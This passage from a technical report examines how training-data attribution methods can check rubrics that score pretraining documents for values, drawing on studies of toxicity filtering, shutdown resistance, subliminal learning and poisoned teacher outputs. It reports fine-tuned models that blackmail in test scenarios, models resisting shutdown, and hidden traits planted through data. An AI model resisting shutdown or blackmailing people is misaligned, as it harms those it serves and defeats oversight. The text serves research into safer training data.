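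The wording check takes little compute because the influence formula also works for texts that were never in the corpus. The developer can have a language model retell a story with none of the query's important words, then compute the influence of the new version. At the speed of the OLMo 3 study, 200 rewritten documents would take about 45 GPU-minutes. If most of the influence disappears, it probably came from shared words.

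Redundancy is harder to see because nothing about the document or its gradient need be wrong. Suppose m documents with the same lesson raise the rate of shutdown resistance by

E(m) = 20 × m / (m + 10) percentage points

One such document on its own raises the rate by 1.8 points, and 100 together raise it by 18.2. But removing one of the 100 lowers the rate by only 0.017 points. Adding up these individual effects for all 100 gives 1.7 points, less than a tenth of their joint effect. Removing half of them lowers the rate by just 1.5 points. So every document in the group would look like a false alarm, although the judge was right about all of them.

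Training on new documents takes the most work, so it makes sense to leave it until the other checks have failed to explain the mismatch. By then the developer should have a specific guess about the missing property, which retraining can test.

### Toxic text in a pretraining corpus

The most thorough work on pretraining text is by Coalson and colleagues, who studied toxic language rather than values. In their first attempt, which failed, they trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, ranked the training examples by their average influence on toxic completions, removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained from scratch. To measure toxicity, they had each model continue a test prompt 25 times and kept the highest score, from 0 to 1, that the Detoxify classifier gave any continuation.

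Removing up to 10% of the examples lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 21%, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 13%. Some of this damage probably came from training on half as much text.

Coalson and colleagues thought this ranking was at fault, partly because of the effect of punctuation and common words and partly because the examples were 2,048 tokens long, so a toxic sentence could make up only a small part of one. A single influence score per example can miss the toxic sentence, and removing the whole example also removes the text around it. Someone who had used this ranking to check a toxicity classifier would have found many influential examples with low toxicity scores and might have mistakenly blamed the classifier.

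Their repaired method, IF-GUIDE, works on tokens:

1. Compute the influence of every token, with a query that subtracts non-toxic completions from toxic ones.
2. Mark the 1% of tokens with the highest influence.
3. Rank the documents by two quantities, the number of marked tokens and the sum of their influence. The ranking uses the harmonic mean of the two after rescaling, so a document with one isolated spike ranks low.
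4. Go down the ranking and select the marked tokens plus one neighbour on each side, until the selection reaches 2% of the corpus.
5. Train a new model that is penalised for predicting the selected tokens.

If T is the set of selected positions in a text x, the training loss is

L = −Σ_(j∉T) log p(xⱼ | x₍<j₎) + λ Σ_(j∈T) log p(xⱼ | x₍<j₎)

With λ = 0, the model still reads the selected tokens as context but doesn't learn to predict them. With λ = 1, it learns to avoid them. The table compares both versions with ordinary filtering for a 410-million-parameter model.

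| Training method | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.57 | 58% | 20.8 |
| Remove examples containing listed words | 0.44 | 42% | 20.6 |
| Remove examples that Detoxify scores above 0.25 | 0.36 | 33% | 20.6 |
| Ignore the selected tokens (λ = 0) | 0.30 | 26% | 20.8 |
| Penalise the selected tokens (λ = 1) | 0.14 | 9% | 21.9 |

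IF-GUIDE did much better than Detoxify filtering, even though the comparison favored Detoxify by also using it to judge the results. However, the difference overstates how well influence identifies harmful text, because most of it comes from IF-GUIDE's penalty. Only the version without the penalty (λ = 0) resembles filtering, and it achieves roughly a quarter to a third of IF-GUIDE's advantage over Detoxify filtering.

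Even that smaller advantage has two possible explanations. Influence may have identified text that the classifier couldn't recognise, or selecting tokens may work better than removing whole examples. The experiments didn't include a classifier that scored short passages, which would have distinguished between these explanations. A developer checking value scores should therefore compare influence and scores on units of the same size.

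Coalson and colleagues also measured subtler toxicity, such as stereotyping, with a classifier trained to detect it. For a 1-billion-parameter model, Detoxify filtering lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.40, and IF-GUIDE lowered it to 0.25. This is some evidence that influence can find text that a content score misses, and it doesn't rely on Detoxify to measure the results. But IF-GUIDE's result again includes the effect of the penalty, and the improvement was smaller than for open toxicity, where IF-GUIDE cut the same model's score from 0.59 to 0.12.

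The repair is also sensitive to its settings. With no neighbouring tokens included, 43% of prompts still led to a toxic continuation. Including one neighbour on each side reduced that to 9%, but including two raised it to 45%, probably because the selection then contained too much harmless text. When λ was above 1, training broke down and the models repeated tokens endlessly. The largest models lost the most fluency, with perplexity rising from 18.7 to 22.2 for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Even after the repair, a few documents full of repeated tokens ranked high for no apparent reason, so some of the misses a developer finds will probably always be errors in the influence estimate.

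### Scoring passages

A value rubric should score passages as well as whole documents. Suppose a 5,000-word page about a film festival includes a 100-word summary of the mining-station story. A judge would reasonably give the page a total score of 0 because almost all of it is about other things, but those 100 words could still account for all of the page's influence on shutdown resistance.

Judging a value requires a longer stretch of text than detecting a toxic word. In the full story, the computer's lie and the engineer's testimony should be separate passages, but neither makes sense in isolation, so the judge should read the whole document before scoring each passage separately. The developer can keep the lowest and highest passage scores along with the total, since a total near 0 may come from a neutral text or from strong positive and negative scores that cancel out.

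To estimate each passage's influence, the developer can add up its tokens' contributions, computed with the rest of the document as context. If one passage accounts for most of the document's influence and its own score fits, the mismatch came from scoring too large a unit of text, and the rubric's questions don't need to change. Grosse and colleagues' warning about the signs of individual tokens still applies, so a surprising sign for a passage needs confirmation, for instance by computing the influence of the document without that passage.

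### Survival stories without an AI

Grosse and colleagues found an early example of texts a value rubric could miss when they searched the training data for passages that influenced an assistant's refusal to shut down. *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), Anthropic's summary of that work, says the top passages for the largest model involve survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs. The mining-station rubric would probably flag the scene in which Hal pleads to stay, but it would give no score to the passage about a man close to death in the desert, because the rubric covers only AI.

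Shared wording is unlikely to explain the large model's influence scores. The researchers translated the query into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the ten English passages that had ranked highest for the English version. The passages' influence on the translated queries was considerably stronger in larger models. An English passage shares almost no words with a Korean query, so a developer whose model handles several languages could use the same check for value scores.

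If the desert passage's influence is not an estimation error, the rubric needs a question about survival that applies to any character, such as "Does someone put staying alive above an order or a duty?" It could also ask whether the text gives an AI fears and wishes like a person's, separately from whether the AI behaves well. A text about a kind robot that dreads being switched off would score well on the existing questions but might still make a model more likely to refuse.

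These are guesses from a few passages for one query, and retraining a 52-billion-parameter model to test them would have been far too expensive. Survival stories are also extremely common, and most presumably don't affect a model's attitude to shutdown. Before adding a question, the developer should check whether its answers predict influence in the unexamined half of the sample. The question must also cover documents that don't mention AI, so a small classifier would have to find candidates among hundreds of millions of pages.

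### Writing about animal welfare

Two 2026 studies of animal-welfare writing come close to testing a value rubric, although both used fine-tuning. *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026) followed up Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck's attribution study of Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates.

In the Wikipedia study, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 118 of the edited texts and 118 unrelated Wikipedia texts, then ranked them all with MAGIC. In each of five training runs, the ten most influential texts for questions about animal welfare were all advocates' edits, compared with only about half for other questions about the same organisations. Text about concrete corporate commitments had more total influence than evaluative scorecards.

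A value judge would probably give a middling score to a neutral sentence about a company's promise to stop using caged hens, and a stronger score to a harsh verdict on the company. Attribution may still rank the neutral sentence as more influential if the queries are questions such as "What is Aldi's animal welfare policy?" These questions test factual recall, and a commitment with a date helps to answer them, whatever its effect on the model's values. The mismatch would then come from the query, not the rubric.

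Brazilek and Dunn measured stance more directly. They wrote 1,000 pairs of passages of about 140 characters each. The passages in each pair described the same situation and were meant to differ in only one of ten features. For example, in a pair about an animal stuck in a ventilation shaft, one passage mentions a "moral duty" to free it and the other a "protocol" for doing so. For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a base model on 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 matching passages without it, and repeated this with five random seeds.

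The models were tested on 50 questions, each with two prepared answers. One answer favoured animal welfare, and the other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. The answers shared nearly all their animal-welfare vocabulary, so familiarity with those words gave neither an advantage. The preference score is the average log-probability per token of the welfare answer minus that of the other answer. The table gives the difference in preference score between models trained with and without each feature.

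| Feature of the writing | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events happening now instead of years ago | +0.069 | +0.069 |
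| First person | Not significant | Not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, and learns the scene from text that only describes one. The results for moral vocabulary and hedging fit this conclusion well. The result for certainty fits less well, because the certainty in the passages could be about plain facts, such as sensors having "conclusively confirmed" that an animal was in the shaft. The certainty effect was the largest in Llama but almost disappeared in Mistral. All five seeds used the same 100 passages, so the significance tests cover variation between training runs but not between sets of passages.

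Before any fine-tuning, both models favoured the welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions, with preference scores of 0.774 for Llama and 0.594 for Mistral. Training often lowered Llama's score with either version of the passages. It fell to 0.656 after training on passages with emotion words and to 0.485 after training on passages without them. A judge that rated the emotional passages as good for animal welfare would have correctly ranked them above the alternative but wrongly predicted that they would raise the model's score. The developer should therefore decide whether a value score predicts a change from the current model or only a difference from the effect of training on similar text.

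For a rubric, the findings suggest separate questions about what a text depicts and what it asserts:

- What happens in the text?
- Does the author or a sympathetic character state a judgement about it?
- How firmly do they state it?

The mining-station story depicts the computer's lie, while the engineer asserts that no machine should have had control of the doors. If assertion matters as much in pretraining as in these experiments, her short testimony might outweigh the longer account of the lockout, in which case the total of −3 would have the wrong sign. Paulo and colleagues found that overconfident bad advice tended to be more influential, which is another reason to score firmness separately. None of this has been tried on web documents, so the new questions should have no weight in the total until they predict influence.

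Attribution did badly on the paired passages. Brazilek and Dunn ranked the passages with MAGIC before settling on direct tests of behaviour. As they went from 100 pairs to 1,000, the effects shrank towards zero and the largest ones changed sign between versions of the dataset. Their validation scores, which compare predictions with the results of retraining, were unstable between seeds. This is probably because two passages that differ in one feature have almost the same gradient, so noise from the order of training can exceed the difference between them. The Wikipedia study avoided this problem by comparing texts on completely different topics.

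This is a problem for checking a rubric with attribution, since the distinctions that matter most are often fine ones within a topic. If attribution gives hedged and firm versions of a story the same influence, hedging may still make a difference. Averaging over hundreds of pairs may help, but if the average changes sign between training runs, only fine-tuning or retraining on the two versions can settle the question.

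The researchers also measured how well each fine-tuned model predicted animal-welfare text. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects, but these nearly vanished when the test used pairs of passages that shared most of their animal-welfare vocabulary, because the models had learned the vocabulary rather than the attitude. Queries based on the log-probability of one side's text could fail in the same way.

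### Traits that the text doesn't show

All the rubric changes so far assume that a careful enough reader could see what makes a document influential. This can be false when a language model wrote the text. In work published by Anthropic, a model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment could spread the same way. The effect, called subliminal learning, occurred only when both models came from the same base model.

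*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* traces subliminal learning to a single vector. When a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) gives a teacher model a preference, the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations. Training a student model on the teacher's outputs, such as lists of numbers, leads the student to learn a similar vector. No question about the content of those lists would reveal this. Measuring the student's activations along the vector could show that it had acquired the preference, but not which documents were responsible.

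Traits can also pass between models that don't share a starting point. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* describes experiments with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model learns from example answers. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on different models' answers to the same 10,000 prompts, taken from OLMo 3's training data. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model tended to blackmail people in a contrived test scenario and to doubt that the year was really 2026. It largely did neither when trained on the answers originally used for OLMo 3.

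The researchers then traced the confusion about dates to 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and the blackmail to 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

A rubric for blackmail would have been unlikely to include a question about role-play. A filter based on such a question would still have failed, because the remaining answers were enough to produce the behaviour. Google DeepMind notes that attribution is poorly suited to such cases, since it usually estimates the effect of removing a few examples and any large enough subset of these answers can cause the trait. In the redundancy model above, each of these answers would look like a false alarm. Replacing the answers, rather than only removing them, also gave the model a different way to behave on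 the same prompts.

In the same experiments, the researchers also took data consisting mostly of OLMo answers and used Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset where one of the two models had refused, and blackmail increased. This is the opposite of what you would expect from a safety rubric, since a judge would normally rate refusing a harmful request as good. The blackmail results were noisy, though, and nobody has explained this increase.

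Attribution may do better than a judge in such cases if the setting is favourable. In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note that language-model judges can work well when a behaviour is obvious from the documents, but that the task is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across a dataset. They studied answers from a teacher model with a planted attitude, with obvious references to the attitude's subject filtered out. Each poisoned answer had a clean counterpart from an ordinary teacher.

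Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the work, gives figures for replacing 1% of the poisoned answers with clean ones. Before the replacement, the student mentioned the planted subject 63% of the time.

| How the researchers chose the answers to replace | Mention rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| At random | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 54% |
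| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic, a version that estimates the effect of a replacement | 31% |

If these figures are right, documents that a judge could barely tell apart differed greatly in influence. According to the same account, the researchers called the task unrealistically favourable, and their preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative. So attribution can detect some effects that reading misses, but developers shouldn't count on it in realistic settings.

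Some of the hidden signals were easier to see than they first seemed. Rosser and colleagues also developed GradDiff, a method for identifying a planted trait without knowing it in advance. According to Barlark, its labels for the four datasets were British spelling where the planted subject was the UK, devotional language for Catholicism, US politics for Ronald Reagan and Soviet history for Stalin. A reader can see British spelling, but a rubric about attitudes to Britain would not cover it. Before deciding that no reader could explain a group of influential documents, the developer should compare their spelling, format and style with those of similar documents that have low influence.

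The risk varies with the training data. Rosser and colleagues cite experiments by Arthur Conmy in which political censorship passed from one model to another even after a classifier was used to remove China-related answers. The classifier found only 4 among 20,000, and the student model trained without them still denied about 35% of documented facts that the Chinese government disputes, up from about 1% before training. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) found no such transfer. The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 45 points higher for censorship on China-sensitive questions than on matched controls, but models trained on its answers stayed at the original model's level. Those models were trained for financial reasoning, while Conmy's prompts covered a much wider range, which may explain the difference. The three researchers' company also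 released a model trained for finance, so it had an interest in a reassuring result.

In pretraining, the danger is probably smallest for human-written pages and greatest for synthetic documents like those Tice and colleagues added. A judge might give two sets of stories about obedient AIs the same scores even though the models that wrote them have different habits. Developers should record which model wrote each synthetic document and its instructions. They can also have two unrelated models write stories from the same outlines, then train one small model on each set. If the value scores match but the trained models behave differently, the choice of writing model matters, and developers need to test the writing models as well as the documents.

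## Groups of documents, and confirmation by retraining or unlearning

A single document in a pretraining corpus has such a small effect on the model that the error in its estimated influence is often larger than the effect. Averages over many documents are more reliable, so a developer who averages the estimated influence of thousands of documents with similar value scores may be able to tell whether such documents push a model in the expected direction.

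### How averaging reduces noise

If the influence estimates in a group have a standard deviation of σ and vary independently, the standard error of the mean of n documents is

SE = σ / √n

Suppose that hostile depictions of AI have a slightly higher average influence on shutdown resistance than friendly ones, and that the true difference is 0.05σ. If the developer picks one document from each group, the hostile one will have the higher estimate only 51% of the time. Larger groups make the difference visible:

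| Documents in each group | Standard error of the difference | Difference divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41σ | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.14σ | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.045σ | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.014σ | 3.5 |

Real documents don't vary independently, because many come from the same websites or copy each other. If any two estimates in a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error becomes

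SE = σ √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Even a correlation of 0.001 between documents' errors raises the standard error of the mean score for 10,000 documents from 0.010σ to 0.033σ, and adding more documents barely lowers it further. Averaging also can't remove an error shared by the whole group, such as the estimator overestimating the influence of short texts.

With very large groups, statistical significance means little. Most groups in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* had about 10,000 documents, and Matlin and colleagues point out that resampling documents would have made almost any difference between groups significant. They resampled whole groups instead and relied mainly on the size of the differences.

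### Why a group's effect isn't the sum of its parts

An average shows the typical effect of one document. To predict the effect of removing a whole group, researchers usually add up the individual influences. This sum can be far too low when documents are redundant. In the previous section's example, removing 100 documents with the same lesson had more than ten times the predicted effect.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for this. Let u_S be the sum of H⁻¹∇L(z) over the documents in group S, and H_q the Hessian of the query's loss L_q. Removing the group from a corpus of N documents then changes L_q by about

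(1/N) ∇L_qᵀ u_S + (1/2N²) u_Sᵀ H_q u_S

The first term is the usual sum. The second adds a contribution for every pair of documents, and this contribution is normally positive if both documents change the model's behaviour on the query in the same way. Adding a second copy of the group changes the sign of the first term but not of the second.

A training set might contain 100 near-identical stories in which an AI resists shutdown. The usual sum might give a rise of 1.0 in the loss on shutdown-resisting answers if they are removed, and a fall of 1.0 if another 100 are added. If the pair term is 0.5, the corrected figures are a rise of 1.5 and a fall of 0.5. The sum therefore understates the effect of removing redundant documents and overstates the effect of adding more. The correction also fails for large enough groups, because adding 200 such stories doubles the sum to 2.0 and quadruples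 the pair term to 2.0. The corrected estimate is then no change, whereas the real effect would more likely level off.

Documents can also reinforce each other. For simple classifiers, Heo and colleagues prove that two similar examples with different labels can have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, because they indicate where the boundary between the labels lies. The same might be true of two versions of the mining-station story, one in which the computer resists and one in which it gives way, but the proof doesn't cover unlabelled text.

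The researchers tested the correction by retraining small models without groups of similar examples. The correction improved the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects in all six settings, by up to 0.67. They also used it to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The average score over seven tasks was 57.3 with the examples that had the highest individual influence, 63.0 with random examples, and 66.9 with the corrected method, which avoids choosing examples that duplicate each other's effects.

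They did not test pretraining, but the result is a warning for retraining tests of value scores, because the 1,000 most influential documents may all repeat the same lesson. The developer should count the distinct stories and sources among them before drawing conclusions about a whole score band.

### Social reasoning in OLMo 3

The largest published study of group influence in pretraining is the one by Matlin and colleagues. They sorted web documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 groups such as literature in question-and-answer forums. They then averaged the influence of each group's documents on four multiple-choice benchmarks:

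| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Social | SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | MMLU Social Sciences |
| Science and technology | ARC-Challenge (school science problems) | MMLU STEM |

This design separates the subject of a question from the kind of ability needed to answer it. Matlin and colleagues took document gradients from the base model and query gradients from the instruction-tuned model, which follows the question format more reliably. A developer could query a finished assistant about its dispositions in the same way. However, the method requires an assumption about the curvature of fine-tuning, which the researchers treated as equal in all directions.

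They converted the group averages for each benchmark to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a group is above or below the average group. SocialIQA's 576 scores correlated at only 0.06 with those for MMLU Social Sciences, 0.09 with MMLU STEM and 0.22 with ARC-Challenge. The correlations among the other three benchmarks were much higher. The paper's text gives a range of 0.76 to 0.86, but two captions give 0.53 to 0.86. The wider range is probably right, because the paper also reports that the average correlation among the three is 0.52 higher than SocialIQA's average correlation with them, which implies an average of about 0.64, below the narrower range.

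The most influential format for SocialIQA was customer support, followed by documentation and lists of frequently asked questions. Technical documentation was the most influential format for the other three benchmarks. Social and scientific reasoning also differed more by topic than social and scientific knowledge did. The largest gap between the two kinds of reasoning was 0.91, on literature, while the largest gap between the two kinds of knowledge was 0.63, on software development.

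Texts about literature in the customer-support format, mostly short questions and answers for book clubs, stand out with a z-score of +16.0 for SocialIQA, compared with −7.3 for MMLU Social Sciences, −5.8 for MMLU STEM and −1.9 for ARC-Challenge. The squares of 576 z-scores add up to 576, so a score of 16 accounts for 256 of that total, or 44% of the variation between groups. By a rough calculation from the published figures, leaving this group out would raise SocialIQA's correlations with the other benchmarks to about 0.35, which would make SocialIQA much less unusual, though still different from the others.

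It isn't clear that this group teaches social reasoning, because questions about why a character did something resemble SocialIQA's questions in form as well as content. The same group also ranked first for a set of justice questions on which the model failed the study's check for better-than-chance performance. Attribution can therefore give a plausible-looking answer for an ability the model doesn't have.

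### The unlearning test

To check the rankings, the researchers used unlearning, which is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents. Each step combined two gradients scaled to the same length:

g = g_retain / ‖g_retain‖ − g_forget / ‖g_forget‖

Moving against g makes the model better at predicting a broad sample of other documents and worse at predicting the chosen ones. Training stopped once the model predicted the chosen documents as badly as the original model predicted shuffled versions of them.

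For each topic and benchmark, one copy of the model unlearned the 200 most influential documents and another unlearned random documents from the same topic. The researchers did this for 24 topics with three random seeds each, making 72 pairs per benchmark. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, a later account of the study, report how many more percentage points of accuracy the model lost when it unlearned the influential documents:

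| Benchmark | Median extra loss | 95% interval | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 | 0.00001 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 | 0.028 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 | 0.227 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 | Above 0.99 |

The test clearly succeeded for SocialIQA, on which the original model had scored 80.3%. The result for MMLU STEM is ambiguous, and the one for MMLU Social Sciences is null. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage than unlearning the influential ones. The paper concludes that targeted unlearning "usually" does more damage, which is a generous reading because only one of the four benchmarks clearly supports it.

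The size of the control groups complicates all four results. The paper calls the random documents matched controls, but each control set had 1,000 documents, five times as many as the influential set, according to the study's data page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026). This makes the SocialIQA result more impressive and could explain the reversal on ARC-Challenge. Redundancy could explain the null result, because if thousands of pages cover the same material, forgetting 200 of them may change very little.

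This resembles a check of value scores in that it covers web documents, pretraining and a 7-billion-parameter model. But the document groups had no value scores, and the benchmarks measured abilities rather than dispositions. An attribution method that works for social reasoning but fails for science questions might work or fail for shutdown resistance.

### Groups formed by value score

To adapt the design, a developer would group documents by topic and value score instead of topic and format. For each topic t, the developer would calculate

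d_t = average influence of low-scoring documents − average influence of high-scoring documents

and then average over the T topics:

D = (1/T) Σ d_t

With the mining-station rubric and a query that measures shutdown resistance, D should be positive. Comparing documents within topics prevents a popular subject, such as science fiction, from creating the whole difference. If there are enough documents, the developer should also limit each comparison to documents in the same format.

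Suppose each of 12 topics has 1,000 low-scoring, 1,000 neutral and 1,000 high-scoring documents about AI. If the estimates vary independently, the standard error of D is 0.013σ, so a true difference of 0.05σ would be almost four standard errors from zero. Computing gradients for all 36,000 documents would take about 130 GPU-hours at the speed of the OLMo 3 study. The neutral documents show whether a difference comes from the low-scoring documents, the high-scoring ones or both.

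The individual values of d_t matter as well as their average. If the score had no relation to influence, 10 or more of the 12 values would be positive only about 2% of the time. If the average were positive because of only two topics, that would suggest the rubric works only for those topics.

Group averages should use unnormalised influence. TrackStar scales every gradient to the same length, so the averages in the OLMo 3 study show which groups' gradients align with a benchmark's, but not how much each group changed the model.

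This design gives up the document-by-document check that made attribution attractive. The developer would learn whether the rubric is right on average but not which stories it gets wrong. An average influence of 0.1 could mean that every document in a band has an influence of 0.1, or that 5% have an influence of 2 and the rest have none. An average of zero could come from strong effects in opposite directions that cancel out.

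Comparing two training runs can recover some of this information. If the influences of single documents within a band correlate well between the runs, the spread within the band is at least partly real, and the documents with extreme influences are worth reading. If the correlation is near zero, only the band averages are meaningful. Averages may be enough for a developer who plans to filter by score, because a filter also acts on whole bands.

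### Removing images from image generators

More basically, single documents might be hard to study because removing one may have no noticeable effect. Zheng Dai and David Gifford of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found this in image generators. According to WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, MIT's August 2026 statement on their paper in *Nature Communications*, they built generators from many small components, each trained on a different part of the data. To find out what a generator would have produced without a particular image, they switched off every component that had trained on it. This gives an exact answer for that kind of generator without retraining.

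For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford measured the largest change that removing any one piece of training data could cause. They did this with 24 generators trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images. The largest change shrank as the dataset grew, an effect they call attribution decay. The decay followed an inverse power law. If the exponent were 0.5, for example, a dataset 625 times as large would make the largest change 25 times smaller.

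Researchers could often remove any single image, or every work by one artist, from a large training dataset and still get the same picture. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) shows an example in which they left out each of 744 artists in turn.

To check whether the decay came from the generators' special design, in which each component sees little of the data, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 separate models at a small scale. They found the same decay. It also persisted when they removed the same fraction of the data at every dataset size, so it doesn't arise only because one image is a smaller part of a larger dataset.

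The finding probably carries over to text in one respect, which is that removing a whole band of low-scoring documents might leave a model's behaviour unchanged. A pretraining corpus has thousands of times more documents than these datasets had images, and many documents teach similar lessons. A band of 100,000 documents is only 0.02% of a corpus of 500 million, while each of the 744 artists would have a share of about 0.13% if all had contributed equally.

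The comparison is weaker in other respects. Dai and Gifford asked whether one particular picture would change, while a disposition is a rate over many prompts and can shift slightly without any single answer changing much. Text models also learn some things, such as obscure facts, from very few documents. Tice and colleagues changed a model's choices by removing about 9% of its corpus, so large enough groups of text can matter.

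Dai argues that if removing a piece of data doesn't change an output, that piece didn't affect it. This is a reasonable definition of individual responsibility, but when a corpus contains copies of a text or many texts with the same lesson, it can make each of them look irrelevant. A value score could be right about such a group even when removing any one of its documents has no effect.

### Ways to confirm a finding

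An influence estimate is a prediction, whether it covers one document or a group. A developer can test it in four main ways. The figure for full retraining assumes a model like those of Tice and colleagues, with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

| Method | Approximate GPU-hours per run | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining without the group | 16,000 | Whether the model would behave differently if it had never seen the group | Which documents in the group matter |
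| Retraining a small model (1 billion parameters, 32 billion tokens) | 233 | The same for a small model, with enough runs to measure the noise | Whether a large model would react in the same way |
| Continued pretraining (7 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens) | 290 | What more or less of this text does at one stage of training | Whether the group caused the disposition the model already had |
| Unlearning (7 billion parameters) | Up to 17 | Whether suppressing the text weakens the behaviour | Whether the model would lack the behaviour without the text |

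The figures for full retraining and continued pretraining come from the training formula and assume efficient software. The unlearning figure is the 6,000 GPU-hours that the OLMo 3 study used, divided by 360, the minimum number of runs its comparisons required.

**Full retraining.** This is the only method that directly tests how the model in question would have turned out without the group of documents. A fair test needs several runs with the group and several without, but *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) calls repeated retraining "computationally prohibitive". The result also depends on what replaces the missing text. If ordinary web pages replace hostile stories about AI, the new model is trained on less text about AI as well as less hostility. Neutral documents on the same topics would be a better replacement for testing a value score.

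**Small models.** Retraining small models is the most practical way to measure both a group's effect and the variation between runs. Retraining at several sizes also shows whether the effect grows or shrinks with scale. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford trained filtered models across two orders of magnitude of compute. They found that filtering tokens reduced unwanted abilities as much as filtering documents did, with less harm to useful ones. Retraining small models fails as a test if they lack the disposition entirely.

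**Continued pretraining** starts from a checkpoint of the real model. The developer trains one copy on a mixture that contains the group and another on a mixture that doesn't, then compares them. This suits decisions about midtraining particularly well. It is less informative about the group's effect during the original training, because a story that mattered early on may have no effect on a model that has already learned what the story teaches.

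A single unlearning run takes roughly a thousandth of the compute of full retraining, so a developer can test many groups. *GUDA* applies the same idea to image models, using brief additional training instead of retraining without a group.

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* also tests a reversed version that needs only one unlearning run for all groups. For shutdown resistance, the developer would make the model unlearn the resisting answers and then measure which score bands the model has become worse at predicting. In the paper's experiments, this version was more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and batch size than unlearning each dataset separately.

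A model that has unlearned a text differs from one that never saw it, because unlearning pushes the model away from the text. If a model unlearns stories in which computers refuse to shut down, it will probably assign lower probability to similar refusals, even if the stories did not contribute to its original behaviour. As a control, another copy could unlearn stories on the same topic in which the computer agrees to shut down. If resistance to shutdown falls by the same amount in both copies, the unlearning has probably suppressed the topic rather than an attitude.

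In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues mention two more weaknesses of unlearning. Suppressed behaviour can return when the model trains on unrelated facts, and unlearning can damage knowledge close to its target. They therefore recommend using unlearning only to screen candidates, followed by retraining or continued pretraining. Their OLMo 3 study stopped at screening.

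### What counts as evidence

The same paper separates five questions that researchers often run together. Its table, slightly simplified, is useful for deciding what a check of value scores has established:

| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it | What that evidence doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Influence estimates for a stated behaviour and a stated counterfactual | That the same data will be useful in later training |
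| What might explain the contribution? | The content, wording and structure of influential texts, with rival explanations | That the model relies on the pattern a reader sees |
| Does the relationship predict new cases? | Predictions tested on data that played no part in forming them | That predicting influence scores means predicting the effect of changing the data |
| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison that also measures side effects | That the explanation was right, or that the change will work elsewhere |
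| How does the data shape the model's computation? | Separate evidence that connects data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data policy is best |

Even if a value score agrees with influence in a held-out half of the sample, that doesn't guarantee that filtering by the score will change the model. A filter could also lower shutdown resistance for the wrong reason. If the judge gives low scores to almost any text about a disobedient machine, filtering may work by removing that topic from the training data, and the rubric's questions about honesty and blame may contribute nothing.

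Matlin and colleagues also require attribution to beat simpler methods, such as ordinary quality classifiers, at equal total compute. Attribution's total includes finding the influential data, testing explanations and turning the successful explanation into a classifier. The compute saved by using a simpler method can go toward training on more text or trying more data mixtures.

Matlin and colleagues' illustrative protocol uses 10 billion tokens to discover a useful property of documents and a separate pool of 20 billion to test it. Each method selects text from the new pool, and at least three models with 1 billion parameters are trained on its selection. Attribution succeeds if its criterion beats the best competitor on new tasks, while accuracy elsewhere falls by no more than 0.5 percentage points and perplexity rises by no more than 1%. If attribution fails for two different target behaviours,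 they would consider their position refuted at that scale.

By this standard, even the toxicity work of Coalson and colleagues is incomplete. They reused their selected tokens in the same corpus, so they didn't show that the property they found would identify toxic text in a new corpus, or that it would beat a token classifier that needs little compute, after counting the compute for attribution.

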